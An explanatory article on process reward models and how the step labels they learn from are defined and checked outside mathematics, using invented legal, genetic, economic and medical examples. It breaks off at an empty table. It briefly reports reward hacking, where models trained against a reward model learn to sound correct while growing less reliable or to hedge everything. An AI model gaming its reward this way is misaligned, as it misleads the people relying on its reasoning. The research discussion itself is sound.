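# Label quality in machine-generated process supervision data outside mathematics

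## Process reward models and the step labels they learn from

Large language models usually work through a hard question in writing before they answer it, producing a reasoning chain, or chain of thought. A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of this chain from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that the step is correct. It learns from step labels, which mark each step as correct or incorrect, usually with a 1 or 0. Developers use the scores to choose among several answers to the same question, or as rewards when they train the language model further. Researchers developed the method in mathematics. In law, biology, economics, medicine and finance, few developers can pay experts to read reasoning step by step, so other language models write most of the labels, and the quality of a PRM depends on the quality of those labels.

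### A labelled chain

An invented example from American contract law shows the parts. A bicycle wholesaler sends a shop a signed letter offering fifty bicycles at a fixed price and promising to keep the offer open for thirty days. The shop pays nothing for that promise. On day 10 the wholesaler withdraws the offer, and on day 12 the shop accepts it. Is there a contract? The reference answer, meaning the final answer that the source dataset treats as correct, is yes. A language model writes this chain:

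| Step | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bicycles are goods, so Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code applies. | 1 |
| 2 | The wholesaler deals in bicycles and is therefore a merchant under the Code. | 1 |
| 3 | A promise to keep an offer open is binding only if the other side gave something in return. | 0 |
| 4 | The shop gave nothing in return, so the wholesaler could withdraw on day 10. | none |
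| 5 | The acceptance on day 12 came too late, and there is no contract. | none |

Step 3 is a fair statement of the general law of contract, but it is wrong here because the Code makes an exception for a merchant's signed promise to hold an offer open. A labeller who knew the basics of contract law but had forgotten the exception would probably mark the step correct.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether the final answer is right, and gives the whole chain one score. Its label for this chain would be 0. Suppose a second chain reached "yes, there is a contract" by claiming that every promise to keep an offer open is binding. That claim is also bad law, but the ORM's label would be 1 because the final answer is right. A careful reader checking the steps would still label the claim 0.

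Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, define a PRM formally as a function from a chain $S = (s_1, \ldots, s_k)$ of $k$ steps to $k$ scores $r_1, \ldots, r_k$, each between 0 and 1. Training compares every score with its label $y_i$. For labels of 1 and 0 the common choice, according to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a cross-entropy loss on each step:

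$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big( y_i \log r_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - r_i) \big)$$

The score for a step depends on the question and on all the steps before it. If the PRM gives step 3 a score of 0.12 and the label is 0, the step adds 0.13 to the loss. If the labeller had missed the mistake and written 1, the same score would add 2.12, and training would push the PRM to score that mistake higher in future. The loss sums these terms, treating each step as a separate classification. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) criticises conventional PRMs for this, because the loss does not model how one stage of the reasoning depends on the one before.

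Steps 4 and 5 have no label because of the first-error rule. A labeller following this rule marks steps correct up to the first wrong one, marks that one wrong, and then discards the rest or treats it all as wrong. The rule avoids ambiguous cases like step 4, which follows from step 3 but is false under the Code, so a reader could defend either label. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, say they record only the position of the first error because of this ambiguity. When labellers discard the later steps, the loss above equals the negative log of the probability the PRM assigns to the step marked wrong being wrong and every earlier step being right.

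A flawed chain therefore supplies only one 0, however many mistakes it contains. A labeller who places the error one step late, at step 4, marks the real mistake as correct in the training data. A labeller who places it one step early gives a sound step a 0 and leaves the real mistake out of the data.

### From step scores to a choice of answer

Choosing between chains requires one score per chain. Suppose the PRM scores the five steps above at 0.97, 0.95, 0.12, 0.40 and 0.35. The minimum is 0.12, the last score is 0.35 and the average is 0.56. The average hides a fatal mistake among sound early steps, which is a concern for any kind of answer that opens by restating the facts. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) instead multiplies the scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct, which gives about 0.015 here. The product slightly penalises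 long chains, but in the paper's tests it performed almost the same as the minimum, with 78.2% of problems solved against 77.6%.

Zeng and colleagues found that, on questions from many fields, the minimum step score worked better than the average or the last score. The first-error rule may partly explain this. A PRM trained only on labels up to the first mistake has not been trained to score the steps after it, and both the average and the last score rely on those scores.

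With one score per chain, a developer can sample N chains for a question and keep the highest-scoring one, a procedure known as best-of-N. A plain majority vote ignores the scores and takes the commonest final answer. Weighted majority voting combines the two by adding up the scores of all chains that share a final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i \,:\, a(S_i) = a} \mathrm{score}(S_i)$$

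Best-of-N and weighted voting can disagree. Say three chains conclude that there is no contract, with scores of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.30, and one chain concludes that there is, with a score of 0.80. Best-of-N picks the single chain with the highest score, so it finds a contract. Weighted voting finds no contract, because the three lower scores add up to 0.95. If the PRM had scored the three flawed chains at 0.12 each for the misstatement of law, both methods would have found a contract. A mistake shared by many chains is therefore especially harmful when the PRM doesn't penalise it enough, because each repetition adds weight to the wrong answer in weighted voting.

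In reinforcement learning, the language model writes chains, receives rewards for them and becomes more likely to produce the kind of text that earned higher rewards. An ORM gives one reward at the end, while a PRM can give one after each step, which shows where in the chain the credit or blame belongs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the reward for a step to the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct. It also warns that a PRM which favours plausible-looking steps can teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Gadetsky and colleagues found that this kind of failure, known as reward hacking, began quickly when they trained against a PRM that had learned from ground-truth step labels.

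Label errors probably matter more in reinforcement learning than in reranking. In best-of-N reranking, a bad score can at worst select a poor chain from the N candidates, whereas in reinforcement learning the language model learns to produce more of whatever the PRM overrates. Rewarding the reasoning as well as the outcome is still attractive in law. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) adds a reward for identifying the relevant sentencing factors to the usual reward for the predicted sentence, because a model can predict the right sentence from the wrong reasoning.

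### Origins in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on answers with feedback on steps, using the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. This meant a step that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the right solution. Every earlier step counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. The researchers removed about a fifth of the data because annotators agreed too little or had flagged the problem as ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

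On arithmetic problems for schoolchildren, a language model that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% wrong, and one that learned to imitate full human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, against 11.4% of the second's, averaged across raters. The raters disagreed widely, even on problems this simple. For the first model, the figure is 7.9% if both raters had to see an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

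Uesato and colleagues also found that their ORM, though trained only on outcome labels, had predictions that matched the step labels more often than they matched the outcome labels (85% against 77%). They cautioned that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. On multiple-choice questions in law or biology, a model can more easily reach the right answer by chance after a wrong step.

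OpenAI then collected human labels on a much larger scale. Its PRM800K dataset, described by Lightman and colleagues, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, all from the harder MATH collection. Labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral meant for steps that were subtly misleading or technically valid but unhelpful. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. To qualify for the main phase, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on thirty screening questions. They stopped labelling each solution at the first wrong step, which reduced the cost and kept the comparison with outcome feedback simple.

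The resulting PRM selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, and clearly beat an ORM and majority voting. On 234 questions from recent examinations in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. Those subjects all rely on calculation, and the researchers said they did not know how well the results would generalize beyond mathematics.

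*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoided the expense of human labels by using rollout labels, which mark a step according to whether a model that continues from it can reach the reference answer. The method produced about 440,000 labelled solutions. The resulting PRM brought modest gains. When it chose among 256 solutions per problem from one large model, accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose to 47.0%, compared with 45.3% for an ORM. Training a smaller model with the PRM's rewards after each step raised its accuracy on the full MATH test from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with an ORM's rewards.

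### Why models write the labels elsewhere

PRMs trained on mathematics were of little use in other subjects. Zeng and colleagues tested several on MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions in fourteen fields, with a weighted vote over sixteen chains per question. One of the best, Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, improved on a plain majority vote by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, but by only 0.35 points in law, 0.31 in biology and 0.53 in economics. Each field had at most 150 questions, so these last three gains each amount to less than one question and are not good evidence of any benefit.

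Researchers responded by building PRMs for particular fields. *LegalReasoner* (2025) argues that earlier verifiers suited mathematics and general question answering, and trains one for the steps of court judgments using labels from OpenAI's GPT-4. *Fin-PRM* (2025) does similar work for financial reasoning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists others for medicine, code, translation and web navigation.

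All of them need step labels, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls obtaining reliable ones without exhaustive human annotation the central challenge for PRMs. Even for grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues used only one dataset because of the up-front cost of recruiting people competent to judge the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues built the first open dataset with step labels across many fields, using a language model to label its 487,380 steps. At an assumed half-minute per step, human labelling would take about 4,000 hours and require lawyers, biologists, economists and specialists in eleven other subjects.

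In mathematics, software can sometimes check steps instead of a reader. Zheng and colleagues describe one project that obtains accurate step labels from formal verification tools such as the proof assistant Isabelle. No such tool can check step 3 of the bicycle chain, which wrongly applies a genuine rule to a case that falls under an exception.

Most existing datasets don't provide step labels either, since they contain only a question and a final answer. Developers are left with two cheap sources of labels. They can prompt a judge model, a language model that labels each step in the chain as correct or incorrect, often with access to the reference answer. Or they can compute rollout labels, which require a reference answer. An error in the reference answer can therefore cause errors in the step labels.

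### Meaning, accuracy and effect

The quality of a set of step labels depends partly on what a 1 means. In *Fin-PRM*, it marks a step as valid and useful, so a true but unhelpful remark might not get a 1. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, it means that at least one continuation reached the right answer. Step 3 of the bicycle chain could therefore get a 1 if one continuation happened to recall the Code's exception and recover. The label would correctly record that a continuation succeeded, even though the step gets the law wrong. Accuracy is a separate matter, and measuring it requires careful experts who apply the same definition to the same steps.

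A count of label errors cannot show what a PRM learns from the labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled the same 860,000 chains twice, once with a judge model and once with rollouts, and trained a PRM on each version. The PRM trained on the judge's labels was better at locating the first wrong step, with an average score of 46.5 against 40.1 on a benchmark for that task. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM trained on rollout labels did slightly better, at 65.9% against 65.3%. A developer who had run only the best-of-8 test would have had no reason to prefer the judge's labels.

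## What counts as a correct step in law, biology and economics

Step 4 of the bicycle example has no clear label because "correct" can mean "true" or "follows from what came before". In mathematics the two meanings mostly agree until the first mistake, so the first-error rule works fairly well there. Steps in law, biology and economics also bring in facts, rules and assumptions from outside the question, so a step anywhere in the chain can be correct in one sense and incorrect in the other.

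### Seven properties behind one label

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the criteria researchers apply to steps and found that the terms vary from paper to paper. They sorted the criteria into groundedness (the step agrees with the question and any documents supplied), validity (it contains no error, or follows from earlier steps), coherence (earlier steps supply what it relies on) and utility (it helps to reach the right answer). Professional fields need a finer division, because steps there are often true but unsupported, or supported but false, and an omission can matter more than anything written. The table applies seven properties to the bicycle case.

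| Property | Question for the labeller | A step that has it | What that step lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Is the statement right? | Article 2 of the Code also covers the sale of cars. | Relevance |
| Follows | Do the earlier steps justify it? | The shop gave nothing in return, so the wholesaler could withdraw. | Truth |
| Supported | Does the evidence supplied back it? | A promise to keep an offer open needs payment, according to the textbook extract in the file. | Truth, because the extract covers only the general law |
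| Relevant | Does it bear on the question? | The wholesaler never signed the letter. | Support, because the question describes a signed letter |
| Makes progress | Does it bring the right answer closer? | Every promise to keep an offer open is binding. | Truth |
| Checkable | Could a reader test it against a source? | The letter offered fifty bicycles. | Progress |
| Complete | Does it include everything the conclusion needs? | The case involves goods, a merchant, a signed letter and a promise to keep the offer open, but the shop accepted after the thirty days. | Truth, because the shop accepted on day 12 |

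REVEAL, an early dataset of labelled chains, labels several of these properties separately. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, asked annotators four things about each step in answers to general-knowledge questions: whether it was relevant, whether it introduced a fact or drew an inference, whether passages from Wikipedia supported the fact, and whether the inference followed. In one of their examples, a chain gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but under their rules the conclusion is still logically correct. The researchers also examined 40 steps that the Wikipedia passages did not support and found that 21 were true, so labels for support and labels for truth would have differed on about half of them.

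Progress is the property furthest from the everyday meaning of "correct". Gadetsky and colleagues note that some researchers define a PRM as a model that estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Others want it to judge the step itself. Lee and Hockenmaier report that researchers commonly train on one kind of label and test on the other. They also cite a finding that up to 51.8% of solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems with the right final answer contained an error.

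A dataset that gives each step a single label has to combine these properties. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the context. *Fin-PRM* requires a step to be both valid and useful. Stricter combinations produce more 0 labels, so a difference in error rates between two datasets may come from the definitions alone. None of these labels measures faithfulness, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines as whether the written chain reflects what the model relied on internally, so a chain can be sound at every step even if it played no part in producing the answer.

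### Error types in law and biology

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) classifies the errors in legal reasoning steps. Students annotated 120 chains that four language models wrote in answer to questions on American civil procedure. Every step before the last counts as a premise, and premises and conclusions have separate error categories.

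| Level | Error type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Misinterpretation | Misreads, misapplies or leaves out part of the law or the facts |
| Premise | Irrelevant premise | Adds something that the answer does not need, even if it is true |
| Premise | Factual hallucination | Contradicts the facts of the case or invents new ones |
| Conclusion | Wrong conclusion from false premises | Reaches the wrong option through at least one faulty premise |
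| Conclusion | Wrong conclusion from incomplete premises | Reaches the wrong option although every stated premise is sound |
| Conclusion | Right conclusion from false premises | Reaches the right option through a bad argument |
| Conclusion | Right conclusion from incomplete premises | Reaches the right option without enough to justify it |
| Conclusion | Right conclusion with hallucinated content | Picks the right letter but misstates what that option says |

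The students found 115 misinterpretations, eight hallucinations and eight irrelevant premises among 537 premises. Hallucinations, which a reader can catch by checking the question, were therefore rare. Misinterpretation is a broad category that includes both misread rules and forgotten exceptions, and the count does not separate them. This scheme also treats irrelevance as an error, whereas in REVEAL an irrelevant step does not make the chain incorrect. The remark about car sales in the first table would therefore count against a chain in this scheme but not in REVEAL.

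*From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) divides omissions into finer categories. Its nine error types, designed for plain-language explanations of Vietnamese statutes, include leaving out a core element, leaving out an exception, missing a cross-reference and simplifying a rule until it loses an important distinction. Step 3 of the bicycle chain would count as leaving out an exception. Overall ratings can hide such errors. Of the four models Le tested, Claude 3 Opus had the highest rating for legal accuracy, 4.71 out of 5, but also the most misinterpretations.

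*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest equivalent for biology. It had annotators with a degree in the subject find and classify the first error in each solution. Of the biology errors, 43.5% involved wrong outside knowledge, 26.2% involved faulty logic, and only 5.8% contradicted the question. In chemistry, the most common error was miscalculation, at 46.5%. A labeller can catch a miscalculation by redoing the sum, but must know the biology or look it up to catch a wrong claim about a protein. A further 19.9% of the biology errors fitted none of the named types, the highest share in any subject, which suggests the list suits biology least well.

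### A legal rule that depends on the court

The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to exceed one's authorized access to a computer. A question might describe a police officer in Georgia who has a valid login to a licence-plate database and runs a search in return for money. One step of the chain reads: "He used his access for an improper purpose, so he exceeded it." In 2020 the federal appeals court covering Georgia read the Act that way, and the one covering California did not. The Supreme Court chose the narrower reading in June 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case with very similar facts.

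The label for this step was therefore 1 in Georgia and 0 in California in 2020, and it has been 0 in both states since the ruling. If the question had not named a state, a labeller in 2020 could have defended either label. The step was relevant and checkable throughout, and a labeller who had only the Georgia court's opinion would have called it supported. A label that was correct when a dataset was compiled in 2020 might now be wrong.

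A step is easier to label when the only difficulty is that the rule varies by place. In Maryland, an injured person who was partly at fault for an accident generally recovers nothing, while in California the damages fall in proportion to the fault. Once the question names the state, lawyers agree on whether the step "she was 10% to blame, so she recovers nothing" is correct.

Applying a settled legal test can still produce a disputed label. Mishra and colleagues describe Marla, who moves from Montana to Denver for a two-year course and isn't sure what she will do afterwards. Her legal home is in Colorado if she lives there with the intent to remain indefinitely. One reasoning step listed the facts accurately and described her intent as "somewhat ambiguous". The researchers' automatic evaluator, built on GPT-4o, marked the step as a misinterpretation because open-ended plans satisfy the legal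 test. Yet the researchers also call her plans ambiguous when they explain why Colorado is the right answer. The step describes her plans fairly in ordinary English but arguably states her legal position poorly. The reasoning chain then chose Colorado, and the evaluator recorded a correct conclusion from false premises.

### A right prediction with an unconfirmed mechanism

Suppose a model is asked whether a drug that blocks an enzyme, K, will raise, lower or not change the activity of gene G in liver-cancer cells, and measurements show that the drug lowers it. One step in the model's reasoning is "K switches on protein T, and T activates G, so blocking K will lower G." The prediction is right and the mechanism is plausible, but nobody has tested the mechanism in these cells, and K might act on G by another route. The measured result only weakly supports the mechanism, because with three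 possible outcomes a wrong mechanism will often predict the right one.

*PertReason* (2026), a benchmark on how cells respond to drugs and similar interventions, scores the outcome and the mechanism separately. It compares the links in the model's explanation with curated reference paths and checks whether they form a connected chain from the intervention to the gene. A step can therefore get credit for its prediction but lose credit for any link missing from the reference paths. A link may be missing because it is false or because no one has studied it.

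Single-score schemes would grade the step differently. It would pass under the rules for annotating physics solutions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which don't count a plausible claim as an error merely because its justification is incomplete. The factuality scale in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) deducts points for unsupported assumptions. The judge prompt in *DC-W2S* (2026), written for biology, offers three choices: correct, incorrect, and neutral for linking steps that make no substantive claim. A substantive claim whose truth is unknown fits none of them. The judge must also assess whether the step moves towards the right answer, so it would probably choose "correct" here.

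A different approach is to make the model show its uncertainty. *PertMind* (2026) requires models to mark unsupported statements about mechanism as inference. A labeller can then give a 1 to "K probably switches on T in these cells", which fairly states what biologists would know, without treating the mechanism as established. However, a model could learn to hedge everything, since a hedged claim is hard to mark wrong, so a guideline would also have to penalise hedging where the facts are well known.

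### An economic claim that depends on the model

A step reads: "Raising the minimum wage from \$10 to \$12 an hour will reduce employment at this firm." Let the hourly output of the $L$-th worker be worth $20 - 0.1L$ dollars. If the firm competes with many others for staff, it can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage, and it stops when the last worker's output equals that wage:

$$20 - 0.1L = 10 \;\Rightarrow\; L = 100, \qquad 20 - 0.1L = 12 \;\Rightarrow\; L = 80$$

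Employment falls by 20, and the step is correct. Now suppose the firm is the only large employer in town, a situation that economists call monopsony. To attract $L$ workers it must pay all of them $5 + 0.1L$ dollars, so each extra worker costs it $5 + 0.2L$, including the raise for everybody else. It stops hiring when that cost equals the value of the extra output:

$$5 + 0.2L = 20 - 0.1L \;\Rightarrow\; L = 50, \quad \text{at a wage of } 5 + 0.1 \times 50 = 10$$

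A legal minimum of \$12 removes the firm's reason to limit hiring, because it must now pay every worker \$12 however many it hires. Seventy people will work for that wage, and even the seventieth produces \$13 an hour. Employment rises from 50 to 70, so the same step is wrong here.

Evidence can sometimes show which economic model fits a particular place, but the same model may not fit another. For *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) collected 10,490 findings about cause and effect from economics and finance papers. They also matched 415 pairs of comparable findings from different studies, and the two findings had the same direction in only about 70% of pairs. Their labels record what each study reported in its own setting, not how the economy works in general.

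Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, used language models to identify 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total, on which a market-oriented and an intervention-oriented economist would expect different results. Of the 20 models they tested, 17 were more accurate when the published result matched the intervention-oriented expectation. If such models labelled economic steps, their errors would probably be systematic, leaning in the same direction. However, the study tested predictions of research findings, and there is very little direct evidence on step labels in economics.

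### A medical chain that leaves something out

A patient has a fever and a cough, and her record lists a severe reaction to penicillin. A language model reasons in four steps that her symptoms and X-ray point to pneumonia, that the illness is mild, so she can recover at home, that amoxicillin is a standard first choice for mild pneumonia caught outside hospital, and that five days of treatment are usually enough. It then recommends five days of amoxicillin. Every step is true, but the recommendation could kill her because amoxicillin is a penicillin.

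The first-error rule requires the labeller to mark where the error occurs, but an omission has no obvious position. Putting the 0 on the third step trains the PRM to treat a true sentence about amoxicillin as wrong for this patient, which may be useful. Putting it on the recommendation adds little to the outcome label that an ORM would use anyway. If no step gets a 0, the whole chain counts as sound in the training data. For a patient with no allergies, the same four steps would lead to the right answer even though the model had still failed to check, so guideline writers have to decide whether to label safe results or safe procedure.

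Omissions are probably the larger danger in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of clinical recommendations, counts harm from inaction as well as from bad advice. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in that study. *IatroBench* (2026) scored the two kinds of harm separately for six models. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score for harmful advice, 0.09, and the second-highest for harmful omissions, 1.13. A labeller looking only for false sentences would have rated it very well. These studies examined whole recommendations, so they do not show how often omissions occur in the reasoning.

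In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) turned about 24,000 Korean judgments into lists of the issues each court had to decide. In a claim on an accident policy, for example, one issue is whether the cause of death was external. A reasoning chain earns up to two points for covering the issues, three for deciding them correctly and five for the final order. Reinforcement learning with these rubrics made models decide issues correctly more often but cover fewer of them. A PRM that judges only what the steps assert cannot penalise these omissions. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice, also lists missing reasoning steps as a separate error type.

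### Where one step ends

A label also depends on how much text it covers. Jacovi and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, while other researchers split chains at line breaks or ask a language model to divide them. Taken as one step, "Employment will fall. This assumes that the firm competes for workers" is correct. If each sentence is a step, a labeller may mark the first one wrong and, under the first-error rule, never reach the qualification.

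Long steps cause the opposite problem. If the first three steps of the bicycle chain were written as one paragraph, that paragraph would get a single 0, and two sound statements would be marked wrong along with the mistake. Sun and colleagues found that some models write short, incomplete steps and others write paragraphs containing several inferences, which made it hard to hold annotators to one standard. They had a language model insert new breaks without changing the wording, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed.

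Step boundaries also affect summary scores. Mishra and colleagues score a chain by the share of its premises that are free of error. In their data, Llama-3-8B wrote an average of 3.66 premises per chain and GPT-4o wrote 5.56. If each chain had exactly one error, Llama-3-8B would score about 0.73 and GPT-4o about 0.82, purely because GPT-4o wrote more premises.

### Carelessness, vague guidelines and open questions

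Two labellers may disagree about a step because one of them was careless, for example by overlooking the word "signed" in the bicycle question. This is label noise, and rechecking the step will usually remove it.

Even careful annotators disagree when guidelines are vague. Jacovi and colleagues examined the steps on which fewer than three of five annotators agreed. One was "Maradona is a soccer player", which annotators had to check against evidence describing him as a former professional footballer. Of the disputed factual steps, 23.6% involved the line between rating categories, and 25.6% involved how much general knowledge to assume. Better instructions can settle many such cases. In a pilot for the physics study, the largest source of disagreement was how to treat an abandoned approach. Yeadon and colleagues then wrote a rule that abandoning an approach is not an error, but making a false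 claim while exploring it is.

Some questions remain open however clear the instructions are, such as how to interpret the computer crime statute in 2020. Yeadon and colleagues found a milder case in a question about metal fatigue that required a standard value for the maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard, so they dropped the question.

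A second round of annotation can help tell these causes apart. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes VariErrNLI, a dataset of about 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators gave labels with reasons, and later judged everyone's reasons, including their own. An annotator who rejects their own earlier reason has probably made a mistake. If the others accept a reason for a label they did not choose, the item probably allows more than one reading. The method could work for legal or biological steps, though it doubles the work for experts.

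Annotators can also agree on a label but define it differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who chose the same label often gave different kinds of reason for it. Two lawyers might both mark a step 0, one because it is false and the other because it is irrelevant. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that annotators also differ in how often they use each label, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that structured disagreement of this kind weakens the case for a single true label. That argument needs some care in law and medicine, where a labeller's consistent habit can still be an error, such as leniency about missed exceptions to a legal rule.

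Many datasets leave out contested items. Sun and colleagues let annotators read each other's reasons over two rounds and discarded the solutions on which all three still disagreed. The Korean legal dataset excludes cases that turn on a judge's discretion. Such filtering makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also tends to remove open questions, since a disagreement that remains after two rounds is unlikely to be a careless mistake. The filtered data therefore provides little training signal for how a PRM should score such questions.

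### Alternatives to a single 0 or 1

If the guideline is vague, it should be rewritten and the steps labelled again, because until then a 1 records only the labeller's guess at what "correct" meant. When a step depends on an open question, it seems more workable to judge it against the assumptions stated in the problem or the chain, and to leave it out of the training loss if there are none. A 1 then means "correct under these assumptions", and the dataset should record them. Another policy is to give a 0 to any step that presents a contested rule as settled, because it claims too much, but this would penalise ordinary argument, since lawyers and economists take sides on open questions all the time.

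A third label would avoid forcing a choice, but existing middle categories mean different things. PRM800K's neutral label is for misleading or unhelpful steps and the one in *DC-W2S* is for linking remarks, so neither marks steps on which experts disagree. Extra categories also create new boundaries to dispute, as the disagreements over REVEAL's ratings show. Language models may use a middle label badly, too. In *EconCausal*, models correctly classified 78% of positive findings and 64% of negative ones, but only 35% of mixed ones and 19% of those with no significant effect.

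Probability labels work with the existing training method. With a label $y$ between 0 and 1, the cross-entropy loss for a step is lowest when the PRM's score $r$ equals $y$, so a label of 0.5 trains the PRM to output 0.5. But that label could mean that the courts are split, that half the labellers were careless, or that half of a model's continuations reached the reference answer. Probability labels also cause problems when scoring whole chains. If a chain's score is its lowest step score, a well-argued chain that takes a side on an open question can score no more than 0.5, and it loses to a weaker chain whose worst step scores 0.6. Multiplying the step scores has the further problem of counting the same doubt twice, since two steps that rest on the same open question contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

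Keeping every annotator's label preserves the most information. Jacovi and colleagues released all five labels for each item in REVEAL, with written justifications and anonymous annotator identifiers, so later users can average the labels, filter them or study the disagreements. They could not do this if the dataset contained only the majority vote. However, collecting several labels per step takes a lot of time. Annotating a step in REVEAL took five to ten minutes, and at that pace, labeling each step in Zeng and colleagues' dataset just once would take roughly 40,000 to 80,000 hours. Using several judge models would be far cheaper, but their disagreements are a poor guide to experts' disagreements. On the contested economic findings, for example, most models leaned the same way.

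Separate 0/1 labels for separate properties may be the better choice, since they remove the confusion over definitions without requiring several experts per step. Step 4 of the bicycle chain would get a 1 for following from the earlier steps and a 0 for truth. The REVEAL experiments offer some support for splitting the question. GPT-3 scored 35.6 out of 100, averaged over correct and incorrect chains, when it judged each chain as a whole. It scored 71.9 when it judged each step for relevance, support and logic and the researchers combined the verdicts, mainly because it caught more of the incorrect chains.

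## Labels written by a judge model

The REVEAL experiments favour asking a judge model several narrow questions about each step. Zeng and colleagues instead asked one broad question about each chain when they built the training data for VersaPRM, their PRM for fourteen fields. The judge had to identify the first bad step, if there was one. Other researchers have since trained models on these labels, so the labels' quality matters beyond VersaPRM.

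### From a question to a set of labels

The questions come from MMLU-Pro and offer up to ten options each. Zeng and colleagues selected up to 500 per field, 5,750 in all, and kept them separate from the test questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote 16 reasoning chains for each selected question. Its prompt contained five sample chains with a blank line between steps and a last line naming the chosen option. The researchers dropped chains that ran past 2,048 tokens or had no readable answer, which left 84,098 of the 92,000.

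The judge was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family. It received the question, the reference answer and the numbered steps, reasoned through them, and returned the number of the first BAD step, or −1 if it found none. The researchers converted this number into labels with the first-error rule, discarding every step after the BAD one.

The judge passed 36,935 chains and found an error in the other 47,163. Each faulted chain has one step labeled 0, so 47,163 of the 487,380 steps, a little under 10%, are marked as errors. Labeling every step 1 would therefore match the judge about 90% of the time, which makes raw step accuracy a poor measure of quality here. The judge may also have some of the same gaps in knowledge as the smaller Llama model that wrote the chains, and it is unlikely to catch a mistake it would make itself.

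### Several faults under one label

Under its instructions, the judge labels each step GOOD, OK or BAD. A GOOD step is accurate, easy to verify and appropriate at that point, and it takes a reasonable direction. An OK step is accurate but redundant, or makes little progress. Both labels become a 1, so the training data doesn't distinguish between them. A step is BAD for any of the following reasons, illustrated with steps that might appear in a chain about the bicycle offer.

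| Ground for BAD | A step it would catch | What the PRM may learn from the label |
|---|---|---|
| False | The wholesaler's promise binds it only if the shop paid for it. | The Code has an exception here. |
| Hard to verify | An obscure state ruling treats a faxed signature as a signature. | Unfamiliar authorities are wrong, even if the ruling is real. |
| Off-topic | Article 2 also covers the sale of cars. | True remarks can be wrong. |
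| Derails the solution | Perhaps the shop could sue for misrepresentation instead. | Exploring an alternative is wrong. |
| Contradicts the reference answer | There is no contract. | The final answer is wrong, which an ORM would learn anyway. |

The rule on verification probably causes the most trouble in professional fields. It tells the judge to accept a step that common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference would confirm, and to mark a step BAD if checking it would take detailed calculations or obscure references. Much of what a lawyer or biologist knows is obscure in this sense, so a step that relies on a real but little-known case can get the same label as one that invents a case. The resulting errors would be systematic because they would fall mainly on specialised steps.

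The instructions also conflict on failed approaches. A step that heads the wrong way can still be GOOD if the approach is logical, yet a step that leads to a dead end is BAD. A judge that sees the reference answer can identify which approaches failed and can easily treat a sensible attempt as a dead end. The list also leaves out omissions, so the chain that recommended amoxicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy would get a 0 only at the recommendation, where it contradicts the reference answer.

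According to its instructions, the judge receives a reference explanation as well as the answer, but the template that delivers the question and the chain has no place for an explanation. The judge is therefore told which option is right without being given an argument for it, which limits what it can check.

### An eight-step chain labelled four ways

Because the judge reports a single position, one mistake can change many labels. In an invented genetics question, a healthy woman whose father had haemophilia A has children with an unaffected man. What share of their children can they expect to have the disease? The reference answer is a quarter, since on average half of the sons and none of the daughters will have it. The last four columns show the labels from a careful reader and from a judge making each of three different mistakes.

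| Step | Text | Careful reader | Error missed | Error found late | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
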